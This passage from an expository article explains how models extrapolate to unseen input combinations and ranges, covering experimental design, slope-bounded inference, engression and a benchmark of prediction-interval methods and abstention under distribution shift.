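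Choosing a design means deciding which interactions to ignore, and testing a larger fraction of the combinations means ignoring fewer. Five treatments have 32 combinations, and the 16 with an odd number of treatments are enough to estimate all five separate effects and all ten pairwise interactions, provided that no three or more treatments interact. With only eight trials, pairwise interactions again distort the estimates of separate effects.

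The savings are larger when attributes have many values. Five attributes with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, and the number an engineer has to collect depends on how complex the interactions may be.

| Assumption | Smallest sufficient number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Effects add | 46 |
| Only pairs of attributes interact | 856 |
| At most three attributes interact | 8,146 |
| Anything may interact | 100,000 |

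The first figure is 1 + 5 × 9. The engineer can choose any combination as a baseline, then measure it and the 45 combinations that differ from it in one attribute. But this design leaves no data for testing additivity, and its predictions can be noisy. For a combination that differs from the baseline in all five attributes, the prediction's variance is 21 times that of a single measurement. Measuring the baseline four times lowers this ratio to 9. Adding some combinations that differ from the baseline in several attributes would reduce the noise further and test additivity.

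### When the combinations arrive at random

Engineers who work with existing data often can't choose the combinations. Mahajan and colleagues prove a theorem for combinations drawn uniformly at random, with replacement. For *m* attributes with *d* values each, the discrete affine hull of the drawn combinations contains every possible combination with a probability above 1 − 1/c if the number of draws is at least

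$$2c\,(md + d \log d)$$

For 95% confidence, *c* is 20. With five attributes of ten values each, the formula gives 40 × (50 + 23), or about 2,900 draws. That is over 60 times as many as the 46 well-chosen combinations, but only about 3% of the 100,000 possible ones. With ten attributes, there are 10 billion combinations, but the formula gives only about 4,900 draws.

The theorem requires *d* to be "sufficiently large" but doesn't say how large, so the figures for ten values are illustrations rather than guarantees. They are probably also far too high. For two attributes with ten values each, the formula gives about 1,700 draws, although only 100 combinations exist. With five attributes, 66 random draws are enough to include all 50 values with 95% probability. Including every value does not guarantee that the hull contains every combination, but a missing value is the most likely reason for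 a random sample this large to fail.

Real datasets are rarely uniform random samples. Fries and colleagues point out that nobody planned their network of ecosystem towers as a whole. The locations reflect local scientific priorities, money and willingness to share data, so towers are dense in Europe and North America and sparse in many of the regions where researchers want predictions. Adding thousands of towers in the same places could leave the same gaps. The theorem also counts combinations rather than examples, and assumes that the classifier is correct for the combinations it has seen.

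Training neural networks on more varied combinations seems to help more reliably than training them on more data. The pretrained models in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* did better on unseen combinations when training covered more of the other combinations. The ordinary network in the IBM and ETH Zurich tests usually did too, although the test combinations also changed. More data without more variety can make performance worse, as Li and colleagues found with hydrogen compounds.

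### Settling for a range

An engineer who can't collect the missing data may still be able to bound the answer. In the wheat trial with fertiliser and irrigation, the yield with both is 7 + γ, where γ is the unknown interaction. An agronomist who doesn't believe that γ is zero may still accept that it lies between −1 and 2, which gives a yield of 6 to 9 tonnes. If the agronomist will accept only that irrigation never harms a fertilised plot, the yield is at least 6 tonnes.

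For numerical inputs, Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, derive the limits from the training data. In the simplest version, they assume that the slope of the function outside the training support stays between its smallest and largest slopes inside. If s_min and s_max are these slopes and x₀ is a training input below *x*, then

$$f(x_0) + s_{\min}(x - x_0) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; f(x_0) + s_{\max}(x - x_0)$$

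Suppose an electricity company has data for days with a cold index of up to 3, and demand is 3 when the index is 3. Across these days, demand rises by 0.5 to 1.2 for each unit of cold. When the index is 6, demand should then lie between 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and 3 + 3.6 = 6.6. The gap between these limits widens in proportion to the distance from the data. If the slope were the same across all the observed days, the two limits would coincide and the method would extend a straight line.

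Data on both sides of a gap give a narrower range. Suppose the company also has data for days above 6, where demand starts at 5, and wants a prediction for a day at 4.5. The data on the left allow 3.75 to 4.8, and the data on the right allow 3.2 to 4.25. Demand must fall within both ranges, so it lies between 3.75 and 4.25.

The assumption fails if the function behaves in a way the training data never showed. If every heater reaches full power at 3, demand stays at 3 on colder days, below the lower limit of 4.5. If the data had included a flat stretch, s_min would be zero and the range would include the right answer. Pfister and Bühlmann say their condition cannot be checked. They also give versions that limit higher derivatives, such as curvature, instead of the slope.

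If the system must output a single prediction, the midpoint of the range, here 5.55, minimises the worst-case squared error over the functions that the assumption allows. The *extrapolation score* is the width of the range divided by the standard deviation of the ordinary noise. A score above 1 means the uncertainty from extrapolation exceeds the noise.

The extrapolation score can be more informative than the distance to the nearest training example, because a function may hardly change in the direction where the new input differs. In simulations, Pfister and Bühlmann drew half the test points from inside the training support and half from outside. Prediction error rose sharply after the first 50% of points when they were ranked by distance, but only after about 75% when they were ranked by the extrapolation score.

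They also tested 80% prediction intervals on two real datasets, predicting a tree's foliage mass from its crown area in one and an abalone's age from its shell measurements in the other. When they withheld a range of crown areas or shell lengths, the standard intervals in some cases contained the true value less than 80% of the time. The extrapolation-aware intervals avoided this, though they were somewhat wider than necessary. This suggests that the slope assumption was reasonable for trees and abalone, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds elsewhere.

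The method accepts categorical inputs only if it does not have to extrapolate across them, because no slope is defined between categories such as "water" and "land". It therefore does not help when combinations of categories, such as bird and background, are missing.

### What the spread reveals about unseen values

*Engression*, a method presented by Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, needs no limit on the slope. Like DExtrI, it assumes that the noise enters before the nonlinear function:

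$$Y = g(X + \eta)$$

Suppose the electricity company measures the cold at an airport, and the cold in town differs from the reading by a random amount η. The highest reading in the training data is 3. The data then contain some information about colder days, which we can extract in three steps:

1. Learn the whole distribution of demand at each reading, not just the average.
2. Compare readings inside the range. If the highest tenth of demands at a reading of 1 starts at the median demand for a reading of 2, the town is more than one unit colder than the airport on a tenth of days.
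3. Apply this at the edge. The highest tenth of demands at a reading of 3 must start at the median demand for a reading of 4, which the airport has never recorded.

This reasoning requires *g* to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and η to have the same distribution at every reading. It also fails if the noise comes from the electricity meter, because that noise is added after *g*. A high demand at a reading of 3 would then be a measurement error rather than a sign of what happens at 4. Inside the training range, the engineer can partly check where the noise enters, because noise that enters before *g* spreads demands more widely where the curve is steeper.

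Shen and Meinshausen prove that the data determine the distribution of *Y* at any distance from the training range if *g* is also smooth and the noise is unbounded in both directions. If the noise is instead added after *g* is applied, two models can agree on all the training data and differ by any amount outside the range. With bounded noise, the data determine the distribution only up to a limited distance outside the range. If the town is never more than one unit colder than the airport, readings of up to 3 give no information about a cold of 5. Larger noise therefore helps engression to extrapolate, although it makes ordinary regression harder.

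Engression learns the distribution with a neural network that takes the input *X* and a random number ε and produces a possible value of *Y*. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|Y - g(X,\varepsilon)\big| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|g(X,\varepsilon) - g(X,\varepsilon')\big|$$

The first term rewards outputs close to the observed value. By itself, it would make the network always produce the median. The second term rewards differences between outputs for the same input, so the network also learns the spread.

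In one test, Shen and Meinshausen predicted one air pollutant from another, training only on the lowest quarter of the input values. They trained networks with three to nine layers, each ten times from different starting points. Ordinary regression networks gave widely different predictions outside the training range. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance and then diverged moderately. They also show that, for certain quadratic models, engression extrapolates in a straight line when the noise is added after the function. A straight line may be wrong, but its errors are usually easier to anticipate than those of an unconstrained network.

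### When a system should decline to answer

A system that can neither predict a value nor bound it should abstain, which requires an estimate of its uncertainty. Many models give a prediction interval, which should be wide when the prediction is uncertain. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested whether such intervals are reliable outside the training support, comparing 12 methods whose intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time.

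The study tested 12 methods on ordinary held-out data, on a moderate shift where training and test inputs overlapped, and on a severe shift. In five of the seven datasets, the severe shift left no overlap. For these five, the table shows how much the typical prediction error grew (the median over the 11 methods that always give an interval) and how often the twelfth method, *weighted conformal prediction*, abstained.

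| What the model predicts | Training range | Test range | Error grew by a factor of | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days | 3.6 | 97% |
| Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 | 100% |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 | 95% |
| Resistance of a yacht hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70 | 100% |
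| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 | 100% |

On these five datasets, the intervals of the 11 other methods contained the true value only 46% of the time on average. For a single method on a single dataset, this ranged from 0% to 100%. How each method failed depended on what it does where it has no data.

Tree methods such as random forests predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. At 40% glazing, two of them predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value they had learned for 25% glazing, when the true average was 25.4. Their intervals did not shift either. Across the tree methods, the intervals contained the true heating load only 2% to 4% of the time and never contained the true yacht resistance.

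The neural networks extended the trend in a straight line, and an ensemble of five predicted a heating load of 24.5, much closer to the true value. But the width of an ensemble's interval depends partly on how much its members disagree, so the interval can be too narrow if they all extend the same wrong line. Across all seven datasets, the ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, but they contained the true value only 60% of the time. Widening the intervals might help, though Lawal and colleagues did not test this.

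A *Gaussian process* predicts from similar training examples, and its *kernel* determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Far from the data, its prediction returns to an overall average and its interval widens. For the ship's turbine, one kernel produced intervals that always contained the true value but were twice as wide as the range of values in the dataset. Tuning on the training data led to a different family of kernels and lowered coverage from 100% to 80%. For the heating load, tuning raised coverage from 8% to 48%. The training data contain no information about how quickly the function changes outside their range, so the right kernel can't be identified from them. Across all the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvement on validation data from the training range had a correlation of only 0.04 with improvement under severe shift.

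### Why weighted conformal prediction abstained

*Conformal prediction* uses the model's errors on held-out *calibration* examples to set the width of a prediction interval. If the errors on 95% of these examples are below 3 units, an interval of about 3 units either side of a prediction should contain 95% of new values. This coverage is guaranteed only if the calibration examples and the new cases are interchangeable. Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting each calibration example by the ratio of its density in the target distribution to its density in the training distribution.

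The new case also has a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as possibly infinite. Suppose 100 calibration examples each have a weight of 1. If the new case has a weight of 1 too, it makes up 1% of the total, and the calibration errors can still account for the required 95%. If it has a weight of 10, it makes up 9%, and the calibration errors account for only 91%. No finite interval can then guarantee 95% coverage, so the method abstains. Outside the training support, the density ratio has no upper limit, which is why the method abstained on an average of 98% of cases in the five datasets without overlap. Lawal and colleagues consider abstaining the correct response.

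The method also abstains when there is overlap but the effective sample size is small. Under the moderate shift, it abstained on 76% of the yacht cases, where the effective calibration sample was 7, and on at most 1% of cases in the four datasets where that sample exceeded 120. Poor weight estimates did not cause these abstentions. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights, using them raised the abstention rate slightly, from 26% to 28%. More calibration data would therefore help here, but under a severe shift the new data would have to come from the target region.

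The few answers the method gives outside the support can still be wrong. For concrete, it answered only 3% of cases, about eight in each run, and its intervals contained the true strength in 67% of those cases. It also can't detect a change in the relation between input and label, which is the problem in the remaining two datasets. One covers engines with a type of fault absent from training, and the other covers an air-quality sensor in its first winter. The inputs overlap with the training data, so the method answered 63% of the engine cases and 32% of the sensor cases. Its intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time on both, but reweighting the inputs can't guarantee this when the relation has changed.

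The calibration examples also have to come from units that are not in the training set. When Lawal and colleagues put readings from the same engine in both sets, the intervals became 10% to 30% narrower, and coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points even without distribution shift. The model predicted engines it had trained on more accurately, so its calibration errors were too small to represent its errors on new engines.

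These results come from only seven datasets, with one type of severe shift in each and at most 3,000 training examples. Tree methods fail because of how they work, so they should also fail elsewhere. The ranking of the other methods changed between datasets, so it gives an engineer little basis for choosing among them.

A system that abstains needs a procedure for the cases it declines. The power plant's operator still has to schedule output for a heatwave. The operator can use a conservative default, add a safety margin or ask an expert, or can measure the plant's output during the first hot hours and use those measurements to predict output for the rest of the heatwave.
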